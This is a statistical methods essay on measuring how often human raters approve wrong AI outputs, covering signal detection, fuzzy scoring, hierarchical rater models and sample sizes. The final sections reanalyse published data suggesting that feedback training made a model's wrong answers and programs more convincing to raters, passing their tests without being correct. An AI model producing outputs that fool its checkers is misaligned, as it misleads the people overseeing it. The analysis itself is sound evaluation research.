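APPS, a set of programming problems, uses the strict rule, so a program that fails one test counts as wrong. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) also reports the average share of tests passed. On introductory problems, the best model passed about 15% of the tests but solved only 4% of the problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses only the strict figure for APPS. Partial credit can mislead because a program that always prints "NO" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem.

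The strict rule can accept wrong programs when the tests are weak, and some APPS problems have only two tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 programs that had passed both tests on such problems and found that eight were wrong. The false-positive rate was below 1% (eight of 886 wrong programs), but the false-discovery rate was two-thirds (eight of the 12 that passed).

Faulty tests cause the opposite mistake, because a single one is enough to make a correct program count as wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) treated the tests as a rater and measured both mistakes in another collection of problems by running the tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem. Many of the original tests were faulty.

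Whether a slow program counts as correct also depends on how correctness is defined. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* uses the term "slow positives" for programs that pass the tests but would exceed the contest's time or memory limits. Such a program is wrong in a contest but may be fine for a small office task.

### The same ratings under three thresholds

Suppose a rater judges 200 long answers of four kinds. The counts are invented.

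| Kind of answer | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | 54 |
| One small error | 60 | 48 |
| Several errors | 40 | 20 |
| Mostly wrong | 40 | 8 |

The results depend on which kinds count as correct.

| Answers counted as correct | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90% | 54% | 1.17 | −0.69 |
| At most one small error | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| All but the mostly wrong | 76% | 20% | 1.56 | +0.06 |

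The rater looks lenient under the first threshold and very slightly strict under the last, though none of the 200 verdicts has changed.

A fixed threshold can also produce a misleading change in F over time. Suppose training turns many of the worst answers into near misses, so that the 140 answers with errors now consist of 100 with one small error, 30 with several and 10 that are mostly wrong. If the rater approves each kind as often as before, F under the strict rule rises from 54% to 69%, even though the rater has not changed and no kind of error has become more convincing.

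Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, found the same dependence in real data. A grey square appeared on a screen for one of seven durations, and people rated how long it stayed there on a seven-point scale. The ordinary formulas required splitting the seven categories into two groups. One participant's d′ was 0.80 with the middle category in the lower group and 0.97 with it in the upper group.

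### Four remedies

Researchers can keep a threshold for correctness and test how much it affects the results, score each claim separately, or require raters to identify the error. They can also use fuzzy signal detection, which gives every output a degree of correctness, s, and a rating, r, both between 0 and 1. Each method defines the false-positive rate differently.

| Method | False-positive rate | Extra information needed |
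|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds | Approved outputs below the threshold ÷ all outputs below it | A graded gold score for each output |
| Claim-level scoring | Approved false claims ÷ all false claims | A gold label and a verdict for each claim |
| Error location | Wrong outputs in which the rater names no real error ÷ all wrong outputs | A list of the errors in each output |
| Fuzzy signal detection | Sum of max(r − s, 0) ÷ sum of (1 − s) | A degree of correctness, and a rating on the same scale |

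Using several thresholds takes the least work for a study that already has graded gold scores, because raters do nothing extra. The researchers should choose the main threshold before seeing the ratings and then repeat the calculation at others. If the false-positive rate rises after training at every threshold, the conclusion does not depend on which threshold they chose. For programs, they could group the failures by the share of tests passed.

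Another option is to leave out the middle cases. In the invented example, comparing only the error-free answers with the mostly wrong ones gives a d′ of 2.12. That figure is a poor guide to everyday performance because the comparison omits the answers that are hardest to classify.

### Scoring each claim

Claim-level scoring makes the strict rule less severe by applying it to smaller units. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used sentences as the unit in a study of AI help for fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. Three trained raters labeled each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was final. The study used sentences rather than whole replies because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences.

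A sentence still counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. The researchers' example sentence about strawberries contains two claims: that the fruit is a source of vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, a sentence with two claims is accurate about 96% of the time.

Scoring rules still matter at this level, as the study also shows. Participants could call a sentence "Unsupported" or "Disputed", and Jain and colleagues counted both as "Inaccurate". A participant who found no evidence for a true sentence was therefore marked wrong, even if they had no view on whether it was true. The researchers also scored "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake whatever the gold label. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but calculating F from these scores would count some of these answers as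 approvals.

The main drawback is the time required. If 2% of claims are false, a study needs about 5,000 claims to obtain 100 false ones. Participants working without AI help rated about 25 sentences an hour, so rating each claim once would take roughly 200 hours at that speed. Raters may also be less likely to notice errors when they are this rare.

Some faults do not belong to any single claim. An answer can omit an important warning, or draw a conclusion that does not follow from its true premises. Some sentences also cannot be checked on their own. One of the examples reads "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", and checking it requires knowing which elements the previous sentence named.

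Claim-level approval rates don't translate easily into rates for whole answers. Suppose a rater approves 95% of true claims and accepts an answer only if they approve every claim in it. If the verdicts are independent, this rater will accept about 8% of error-free answers with 50 claims.

### Naming the error

A rater can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. The rater in the first section rejected 70 of 100 wrong outputs. If they named a real error in only 50 of those 70, the other 20 rejections were lucky or rested on a vague suspicion. Reporting the 50% (50 of 100 wrong outputs) beside the usual rates shows how often the rater found what was wrong.

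Substituting this figure into the d′ formula would be a mistake, because the rule penalises unexplained rejections only when the output is wrong. With H at 0.80, counting the 20 lucky rejections as approvals lowers d′ from 1.37 to 0.84. A rater who rejected half of all outputs at random and never named an error would have a hit rate of 50% and a "false-positive rate" of 100%. Those rates would suggest that the rater prefers wrong answers, even though the rater is only guessing.

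Researchers must also decide what counts as naming an error. In programming, an input that makes a program fail proves the program is wrong, even if the rater cannot find the faulty line. Wen and colleagues describe a wrong program from the starting model in which the error was easy to locate because the faulty step had its own function. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on tests. Requiring raters to name the exact line would therefore penalise them for code that is hard to read.

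In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions from a test of critical thinking, and collected their written reasons along with their verdicts. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final yes-or-no conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so these answers were partly correct. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The main analysis used only the verdicts, which the researchers grouped by answer length.

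| Length of answer | H | F | 95% interval for F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | 58–87% | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 29–64% | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 51–83% | 0.32 | −0.66 |

The rates are estimates from a statistical model, and d′ and c are calculated from them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" for catching errors, but the study is too small to establish this. Its seven wrong answers average just over two per length, so one unusually obvious error could produce the pattern. The researchers also did not write long and short versions of the same answer, and the longest answer had only 150 words.

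The data do support the more modest claim that these participants often approved a wrong conclusion when sound reasoning preceded it. Scoring their written reasons could show how many participants overlooked the contradiction and how many saw it but judged the answer mainly on its reasoning.

### Fuzzy signal detection

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, allow one output to be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. If the signal is correctness, the four outcomes are:

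hit = min(s, r)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

A rating higher than the output deserves counts at least partly as a false alarm, and one that is too low counts at least partly as a miss. The values for hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection always add up to 1. When s and r can only be 0 or 1, the formulas give the ordinary four outcomes.

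| Output | s | r | Hit | False alarm | Miss | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The hit rate is total hits divided by total s, or 1.75/2.0 = 0.875. The false-positive rate is total false alarms divided by total 1 − s, or 0.5/1.0 = 0.50. The usual formula gives a d′ of 1.15, though three outputs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

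The method works only if s and r measure the same kind of thing. A rater who finds the one false claim among 50 may correctly put the chance that the answer is error-free at 0%. If s is 0.98, the formulas count that correct judgment as a miss of 0.98. To avoid this, raters would have to say how much of the answer is correct, but Wen and colleagues asked a different question. Parasuraman and colleagues advise against comparing results across systems when the match between the two scales is doubtful.

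A more serious problem is that the formulas can give a high d′ to someone who has not read the outputs. If two outputs have s at 0.2 and 0.8 and a rater answers 0.5 for both, the hits total 0.7 out of 1.0 and the false alarms 0.3 out of 1.0. This gives a d′ of 1.05, even though the rater did not distinguish between the outputs.

This makes the main experimental evidence for the method hard to interpret. Szalma and Hancock found that fuzzy analysis usually gave higher sensitivity than ordinary analysis when people used the seven-point scale. But in their first experiment, pressing the middle key on every trial would have given a fuzzy d′ of about 1.13. One participant scored 1.11 in the harder condition, against about 0.36 by the ordinary method. The comparison is rough because they fitted their values across three sets of instructions, but at least some of the apparent gain probably comes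 from the formulas. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the ratings among the outputs and recalculating d′. Only the excess over the shuffled value would be evidence of discrimination.

Yes-or-no verdicts cause a different distortion. If s is 0.6, approval is the closest verdict a rater can give, but the formulas count it as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm. When Szalma and Hancock allowed only two responses, fuzzy sensitivity was lower than ordinary sensitivity for both participants they could compare.

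The meaning of the criterion is also unsettled. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Szalma and O'Connell (2011) found in simulations that fuzzy data met the assumptions of normal distributions and equal variances. However, they concluded that the idea of a fuzzy criterion needed more theoretical work.

Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest correlating s with r. Ratings unrelated to correctness would then score about zero, and a rater who ranks outputs well but avoids the ends of the scale would still score almost as high as one who uses the full scale. However, a correlation doesn't measure leniency, so it can replace d′ but not c.

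### Typos and fatal bugs

Approving a program with a misspelled message does less harm than approving one that deletes a customer's data. The share of tests a program passes does not measure that harm, because a fatal bug may cause only one test to fail.

Researchers can give each wrong output a weight, w, for the seriousness of its errors and calculate a weighted false-positive rate:

weighted F = total w of approved wrong outputs ÷ total w of all wrong outputs

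Suppose 80 wrong programs have minor faults with a weight of 1, and 20 have fatal bugs with a weight of 10.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults approved | 40 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Fatal bugs approved | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 42% | 42% |
| Weighted false-positive rate | 21% | 79% |

The ordinary rate doesn't show that the second rater approves every fatal bug. But the weighted rate depends on the choice of 10 as the weight for a fatal bug, and a few serious cases dominate it. If the first rater approved one more fatal bug, their ordinary rate would rise by 1 point and their weighted rate by 3.6 points.

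Fuzzy signal detection can include severity in s. In an air traffic example, where the signal is danger, Parasuraman and colleagues set s at 1 for a collision, 0.9 for two aircraft at the legal minimum of five nautical miles apart, and 0.5 for aircraft ten miles apart. Danger is easier to put on a single scale than correctness. A medical answer that makes 49 true statements and recommends one lethal dose is almost entirely correct but extremely dangerous, and a single value of s cannot express both.

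Most studies of AI outputs would be clearer if they reported a separate false-positive rate for each level of severity. In the table, the first rater's rates are 50% for minor faults and 10% for fatal bugs, and the second rater's are 28% and 100%. Readers can then apply their own weights, although a study would need enough fatal bugs to estimate that rate reliably.

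## How should differences between raters and between items be handled?

A single table of hits and false positives ignores differences between raters and differences in how hard the outputs are to judge. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 1.5. The lenient one approves 93% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and the strict one approves 50% and 7%. If they judge equal numbers of outputs, their combined table has a hit rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 28%. That gives a d′ of 1.15, which is lower than either rater's.

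Pooling raters who differ in skill causes similar errors. Raters with d′ values of 0.5 and 2.5, both with a criterion of 0, have an average d′ of 1.5 but a pooled d′ of 1.33. Trippas and colleagues show that pooling two people of unequal skill also distorts the ROC curve. In their example, each person's signal and noise distributions are equally wide, but pooling makes the signal distribution look 32% wider than the noise distribution. A slope of about 0.76 in pooled ratings could therefore come entirely from mixing good and bad raters.

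Calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging avoids both problems, if each rater has judged enough outputs. But it doesn't account for differences between outputs.

### Outputs that fool everyone

Some of the variation in a rater's impressions is the rater's own noise from one day to the next. But outputs also differ from one another, so some wrong ones look convincing to nearly everybody. If the rater's own noise has a variance of 1 and the outputs of each kind add a variance of σ², then combining all the outputs gives:

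pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

When differences between outputs add as much variance as the rater's own noise, σ² is 1 and a d′ of 1.5 appears as 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. More data will not remove this error. Pratte and Rouder (2011) warn that averaging over items or people in models of this kind also makes the reported intervals unreliable.

A d′ of 1.06 correctly describes how well the rater sorts this mix of outputs, and like the bell curves in the first section, it includes both sources of variation. The 1.5 describes the gap between a typical correct output and a typical wrong one, relative to the rater's own noise. Comparisons of pooled d′ can mislead, however. If training left that gap at 1.5 but raised σ² from 0.5 to 1.5, the pooled d′ would fall from 1.22 to 0.95. A reader would conclude that wrong outputs had become more convincing on average, when they had only become more varied.

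Researchers know about this problem and pool the data anyway. Rouder, Morey and Pratte (2015) explain that each rater usually judges each item once, so without pooling there is only one yes or no for each pair of rater and item, which is too little to calculate a rate.

### Raters who approve everything

d′ also can't be calculated separately for a rater whose hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Each participant in Palod and colleagues' study judged four correct answers, and someone whose true hit rate is 75% would approve all four about 32% of the time.

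The 1/(2N) rule from the first section changes four out of four to 3.5 out of four, or 0.875. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four cells in every rater's table, whether or not the rates are extreme, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of five, or 0.90. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules on simulated observers. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always erred on the low side, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction.

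Both rules did worse with lenient observers. For a true d′ of 1 and a false-positive rate of 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56 in tests of 100 trials. This bias is a problem here because a rater who only became very lenient would seem to have lost almost half of their discrimination.

When each rater judges few outputs, pooling the raters' judgments can be better than averaging their individual d′ values. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data*, found that pooled d′ was less biased with few trials per person and averaged d′ was less biased with many. The crossover point depends on the true d′, how lenient people are and how much their cutoffs vary, so no single minimum number of trials applies to every study.

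### A model with a term for each rater and output

A hierarchical model avoids the choice between pooling and averaging by estimating the raters, the outputs and the overall effects together. For yes-or-no verdicts it can take the form of a probit regression, which predicts the z-value of the chance of approval:

z(chance of approval) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂T + β₃CT + u + vC + w

C is +½ if the output is correct and −½ if it is wrong. T is +½ if the output comes from the feedback-trained model and −½ if it comes from the starting model. Each rater has a u, their leniency relative to other raters, and a v, their relative skill. Each output has a w, which is positive if raters approve it more readily than other outputs of its kind. The model treats u, v and w as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely each one varies.

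With this coding, the four β coefficients have direct meanings:

- β₀ is −c, averaged over the two models, so a higher value means more leniency.
- β₁ is d′, averaged over the two models.
- β₂ is the change in leniency after training.
- β₃ is the change in d′ after training.

Statistical software often codes categories as 0 and 1 by default, which changes what the coefficients mean. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) recommends the ±½ coding because it puts the intercept halfway between z(H) and z(F), where it equals −c. The table applies both codings to the two explanations from the first section, where the false-positive rate rose from 30% to 47%.

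| Coefficient | Pure leniency, ±½ | Pure loss, ±½ | Pure leniency, 0/1 | Pure loss, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (β₀) | 0.38 | 0.27 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Correctness (β₁) | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Training (β₂) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Interaction (β₃) | 0 | −0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |

Under 0/1 coding, the training coefficient is 0.44 in both cases because it measures the change in z(F). Interpreting it as the change in leniency would lead to the wrong conclusion about the second case. The interaction is the same under both codings. Coding the categories as −1 and +1 instead would halve β₁ and quarter β₃.

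An actual analysis needs a few more terms. If the same raters judge both models, training may affect some raters more than others, so u and v should each have a counterpart that depends on T. If both models answer the same questions, each question needs a term too, since a confusing question can make both answers hard to judge. The spread of w should also be free to differ between correct and wrong outputs and between the two models. Otherwise, a change in spread may appear as a change in d′.

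The coefficients give the approval rate for a typical rater judging a typical output, which can differ from the average rate across all raters and outputs. If the model gives a 30% chance that a typical rater approves a typical wrong output, and differences between raters and between outputs add a total variance of 1, the average false-positive rate is about 36%.

### Partial pooling

The model estimates each rater's false-positive rate partly from that rater's own verdicts and partly from everyone else's. Suppose raters approve 50% of wrong outputs on average and their z(F) values have a standard deviation of 0.4. The model's estimate is about 57% for a rater who approves three out of four wrong outputs and about 73% for one who approves 75 out of 100, because 100 verdicts are stronger evidence than four that a rater is unusual.

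This also handles extreme rates. A rater who approves everything gets a high but finite estimate, so there is no need to add 0.5 to the counts.

Estimating each person's d′ separately makes people look more different than they are, because chance error adds to the spread of the estimates. In the memory data analysed in the tutorial, where 48 people each made 300 judgments, the standard deviation of d′ between people was 0.44 when calculated by hand and 0.42 in the hierarchical model. Partial pooling had little to correct because each person made so many judgments, but it would have a great deal to correct if each had made only eight.

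### Fifty raters and twenty outputs

Treating outputs as interchangeable can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose 50 raters all judge the same 40 wrong outputs, 20 from the starting model and 20 from the trained model, on different questions. A researcher calculates each rater's false-positive rate for each model and runs a paired t-test on the 50 differences. If the trained model's 20 outputs happen to be unusually convincing, they will raise all 50 raters' false-positive rates for that model, but the test will treat the 50 differences as independent evidence.

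If differences between outputs accounted for 20% of the variance in verdicts and differences in raters' leniency for 10%, then at a false-positive rate near 50%, the t-test would give a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points for the difference. The standard error for a fresh set of outputs would be about 7.3 points. If training had no effect at all, the test would still give a significant result about 60% of the time instead of 5%.

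This is less of a problem for Wen and colleagues' per-rater tests if each output went to only one or a few raters.

Ignoring differences between raters is equally risky. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to compare two simulated models. They made one model slightly worse by randomly altering some of its responses. In one dataset, 123 people had rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. In a dataset of social media comments, the same people had rated all the comments in each batch of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

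Such omissions can change a study's conclusions. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed 1,500 Reddit comments that people had rated for offensiveness. An earlier analysis, which had a term for each comment but none for each rater, had found effects of raters' personal characteristics. With terms for both, no characteristic had a reliable effect on its own, though age and gender still affected how people responded to certain words. Maurer and colleagues think the added rater term may explain the difference, but their method also shrinks small effects toward zero, which may have contributed.

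### More raters or more outputs?

Suppose raters judge 125 wrong outputs once each and approve about half. Ignoring differences between raters, the standard error of the false-positive rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/125), or about 4.5 percentage points. If each rater judges several outputs, their leniency adds to it. For R raters and N wrong outputs with k judgments each, shared out evenly and at random, the variance is roughly:

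0.25 × [a/R + b/N + (1 − a − b)/(Nk)]

Here a is the share of variance that comes from raters, and b is the share that comes from outputs. The table keeps a at 10% and b at 20%.

| Raters | Wrong outputs | Judgments per output | Total judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 1 | 125 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 125 | 1 | 125 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 125 | 5 | 625 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 625 | 1 | 625 | 5.3 |
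| 50 | 125 | 5 | 625 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 625 | 1 | 625 | 2.9 |

Spreading the original 125 judgments over 50 raters lowers the standard error more than having ten raters make five times as many judgments. With ten raters, the standard error cannot fall below 5 points, however many outputs they judge. For a fixed number of judgments and raters, judging new outputs is better than repeating judgments, although a study needs some repeats to measure how much outputs vary.

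If the same raters judge two models, their general leniency cancels out of the difference between the models. But each model has its own sampling error, so with 125 wrong outputs per model, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points. A real change would have to be about 18 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is roughly the size of the rise that Wen and colleagues found in programming. Detecting a 10-point change with the same probability would require nearly 400 wrong outputs per model.

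Changes in d′ are even harder to detect because they also depend on the hit rate. In the first section's example of a pure loss of discrimination, d′ falls by 0.44. If raters judge 125 correct and 125 wrong outputs from each model, the standard error of this change is about 0.24, so the 95% interval would include zero. The standard error of the change in c is only half as large, so a study of this size would clearly detect a purely lenient shift of 0.44 but could miss an equally large loss of discrimination. Detecting the loss with 80% probability would take about 300 correct and 300 wrong outputs from each model, before allowing for variation between raters and between outputs.

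### How much do raters and items vary?

The shares in the planning table are assumptions, and recent studies suggest that the right values depend heavily on the task.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement among nine people who rated 300 language model responses. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Agreement on absolute scores was just as high, so the raters hardly differed in leniency either.

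At the other extreme, *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed ratings of emojis that language models produced for sentences. The rater's identity accounted for 29% of the random variation, the combination of rater and item for another 23%, and the item alone for 7%. Removing any one of the three raters could change which model came first, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last. The study estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with its 290 items would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of items. The estimate of rater variance is rough because it comes from three people.

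Most evaluation probably lies between these two. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. They all agreed on about a quarter of the items, and their average agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.33.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with separate terms for 117 raters and 200 dialogues about films. Differences between dialogues explained 30% of the variance in single ratings of accuracy, but only 12% in ratings of how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five ratings per dialogue raised the reliability to 0.69 for accuracy and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. The recommenders were people, so these figures may not apply to AI outputs.

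Müller and colleagues also report a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities when they leave out the rater term, and they attribute this to differences in how strict the raters were. That explanation is doubtful, because leaving out the term should mostly move rater variance into the residual, and the dialogues' share of the total variance would stay about the same. The zeros seem more likely to come from a fault in fitting the model.

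None of these studies measures variation in yes-or-no verdicts on outputs with gold labels, so a small pilot in which several raters judge the same outputs would be a better basis for planning.

### Crowdsourcing models

People who collect labels for machine learning use their own models of raters, usually when nobody knows the right answer. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It gives each rater a sensitivity and a specificity, which correspond to H and 1 − F, and infers the true labels from the raters' votes. "Sensitivity" here means the hit rate, not d′.

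The Dawid–Skene model assumes that all items of one kind are equally hard. If five raters each approve 30% of wrong outputs independently, all five will approve a given wrong output only 0.2% of the time, and a majority vote will approve it 16% of the time. But if the same 30% of wrong outputs fool every rater, a majority vote will also approve 30%, and adding raters won't lower that rate.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, tested this assumption on five dentists' verdicts on about 4,000 X-rays and nearly 200 online workers' verdicts on about 3,000 pairs of sentences. The Dawid–Skene model predicted more items with divided votes than there were. Models that gave each item its own difficulty matched the votes better. The most accurate predictions came from a version that also let items differ in how sharply they separate good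 raters from bad ones. Adding a chance of guessing correctly did not help. For the online workers, no version fitted the individual ratings well.

Item difficulty in a crowdsourcing model plays roughly the same role as w in the probit model. The main difference is that the probit model uses gold labels, while a crowdsourcing model has to infer which outputs are correct. If most raters approve a wrong output, the crowdsourcing model will probably label it correct and count their approvals as hits, when they are the false approvals the study needs to count.

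These models also allow two explanations for the same votes: either the raters are good, or they are systematically wrong and all the labels are reversed. Han and colleagues rule out the second explanation by requiring every rater to do better than chance, which means that H must exceed F. That assumption is sensible for dentists but would be poor for Wen and colleagues' reading task, where raters were wrong more than half the time after one form of training. With gold labels, the probit model does not need this restriction and can give a negative d′.

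### What the data may not identify

Even with gold labels, the probit model cannot separate d′ from the item variance σ² using the data alone if each output receives only one judgment. A wrong approval could reflect a convincing output or a rater's momentary carelessness. The data determine only the ratio d′/√(1 + σ²), so a d′ of 1.5 with σ² = 1 fits as well as a d′ of 1.06 with σ² = 0. Any separate estimate of σ² comes from the prior, which is the researcher's assumption about plausible values.

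Similarly, if each rater sees only one of the two models, researchers cannot tell how training affected any individual rater. They can still measure the average effect if they assigned raters at random.

Repeated judgments can also show why the two curves differ in width. If the variance between items (σ²) is 1 for wrong outputs and 0.28 for correct ones, the wrong-output curve is 25% wider, even when each rater's own noise has a variance of 1 for both kinds. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* describes models that include the width of one curve as a free parameter.

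The most common difficulty is that raters see few wrong outputs. Someone who checks 40 outputs from a model that is right 95% of the time will see about two errors, and with two errors their observed false-positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Partial pooling will give this rater a believable estimate, but it will be close to the group average whatever the rater did. With enough raters, the estimated average false-positive rate may still be precise, but the statistical model cannot identify which raters are poor at catching errors, and its estimate of how much they differ will depend heavily on the prior. An employer who wants to choose or train individual raters has to show each of them many more wrong outputs than they would normally see, which may make them more alert than in ordinary work.

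## Did feedback training lower discrimination or raise leniency?

The published figures from Wen and colleagues suggest that feedback training lowered raters' discrimination. In all three comparisons, practically all the extra approvals after training went to wrong outputs, whereas more lenient raters would also have approved more correct ones. The estimated d′ fell by 0.36 in the reading task with the general reward, by 0.80 with the task-specific reward and by 0.58 in programming. The smallest fall could be due to chance, and all three estimates are rough.

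Wen and colleagues did not calculate hit rates, d′ or c. The values below come from a reanalysis of their published figures.

### Recovering the hit rate

Three overall figures are enough to recover H and F: the share of outputs that are correct (p), the share that raters approve (A) and the share of verdicts that are wrong (E). The first formula below is the one given earlier for raw approval, and the second is one minus the formula for accuracy:

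A = pH + (1 − p)F

E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Adding the two equations counts the approved wrong outputs twice and every correct output once. Subtracting the second from the first removes the approved wrong outputs. Solving for the two rates gives:

H = (A − E + p) / (2p)

F = (A + E − p) / [2(1 − p)]

The rater in the first section approved 55% of all outputs and misjudged 25%, and half of the outputs were correct. The formulas correctly return an H of (0.55 − 0.25 + 0.50)/1 = 0.80 and an F of (0.55 + 0.25 − 0.50)/1 = 0.30.

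### Where the extra approvals went

The same algebra works on changes. As a share of all outputs, approved correct outputs change by half of (change in A − change in E + change in p), and approved wrong outputs change by half of (change in A + change in E − change in p). With the general reward, approval (A) rose by 9.4 points, the error rate (E) rose by 7.4 and correctness (p) fell by 1.8.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Change in error rate | Approved correct outputs | Approved wrong outputs |
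|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | +7.4 | +0.1 | +9.3 |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | +15.6 | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | about 0 | about +14.3 |

(All figures are percentage points of all outputs.)

The last two rows hold correctness constant because Wen and colleagues write that training "barely increases correctness". This assumption has little effect, since a two-point rise in correctness would move only one point from the last column to the one before it.

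With the task-specific reward, raters approved fewer correct answers after training than before. Greater leniency cannot do that on its own.

In programming, the raters' own tests may explain why the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues report that the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. A rater who approves whatever passes their tests would approve more of the trained model's wrong programs without lowering their standard.

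### Estimates of d′ and c

Converting the changes into d′ and c requires starting levels. Chandna and colleagues put the starting model's accuracy on the reading task at about 52%. For programming, they measured 35% with the released starting model and describe this as similar to the original figure. The table below uses 52% for both reading comparisons because both began from the same model.

It also uses the published false-positive rate before training as the starting F. The starting H then follows from the error rate, and applying the changes above to F and H gives both rates after training.

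| | H, before → after | F, before → after | d′, before → after | c, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.46 → 0.09 | −0.15 → −0.40 |
| Reading, task-specific | 55% → 46% | 41% → 64% | 0.36 → −0.44 | 0.05 → −0.12 |
| Programming | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.07 → −0.22 |

If each rate comes from about 100 independent judgments, the 95% intervals for the changes are roughly as follows.

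| | Change in d′ | 95% interval | Change in c | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.14 | −0.25 | −0.50 to 0.00 |
| Reading, task-specific | −0.80 | −1.30 to −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.42 to 0.08 |
| Programming | −0.58 | −1.09 to −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.54 to −0.03 |

The criterion, c, fell in all three comparisons, but it would fall by half as much as d′ even if the only change were that wrong outputs became more convincing. The programming results fit that pattern almost exactly. With the general reward, c fell by slightly more than half as much as d′, so raters may also have become slightly more lenient.

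However, the rates give only the cutoff's position relative to the correct and wrong outputs. H would also have stayed the same if raters had lowered their cutoff and correct outputs had become less convincing by the same amount. Discrimination would still have fallen, but raters would also have become more lenient, and this could not be detected from the rates alone.

### Worse than guessing

After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is almost enough to determine the sign of d′. If raters approve correct outputs at least as often as wrong ones, their error rate is highest when they approve everything or reject everything. They then misjudge all the wrong outputs or all the correct ones, so their error rate cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. An error rate of 58.5% therefore means that F exceeds H, so d′ is negative, for any correctness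 between 41.5% and 58.5%, whatever the starting rates were.

A negative d′ means that raters were more likely to approve wrong answers than correct ones. Raters who had stopped paying attention and clicked at random would have a d′ of zero. The estimate is −0.44, with a 95% interval of about −0.79 to −0.09, so there is moderate evidence that d′ is below zero.

### Could leniency alone fit?

If training changed only the raters' cutoff, the distance between the curves for correct and wrong outputs stayed the same, and the cutoff moved far enough to produce the published rise in approval. The size of that shift determines how many of the new approvals should have gone to correct outputs, and therefore what the error rate should have become.

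| | Error rate before | After, if only leniency changed | After, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 41.6% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 42.7% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 36.4% | 45.7% |

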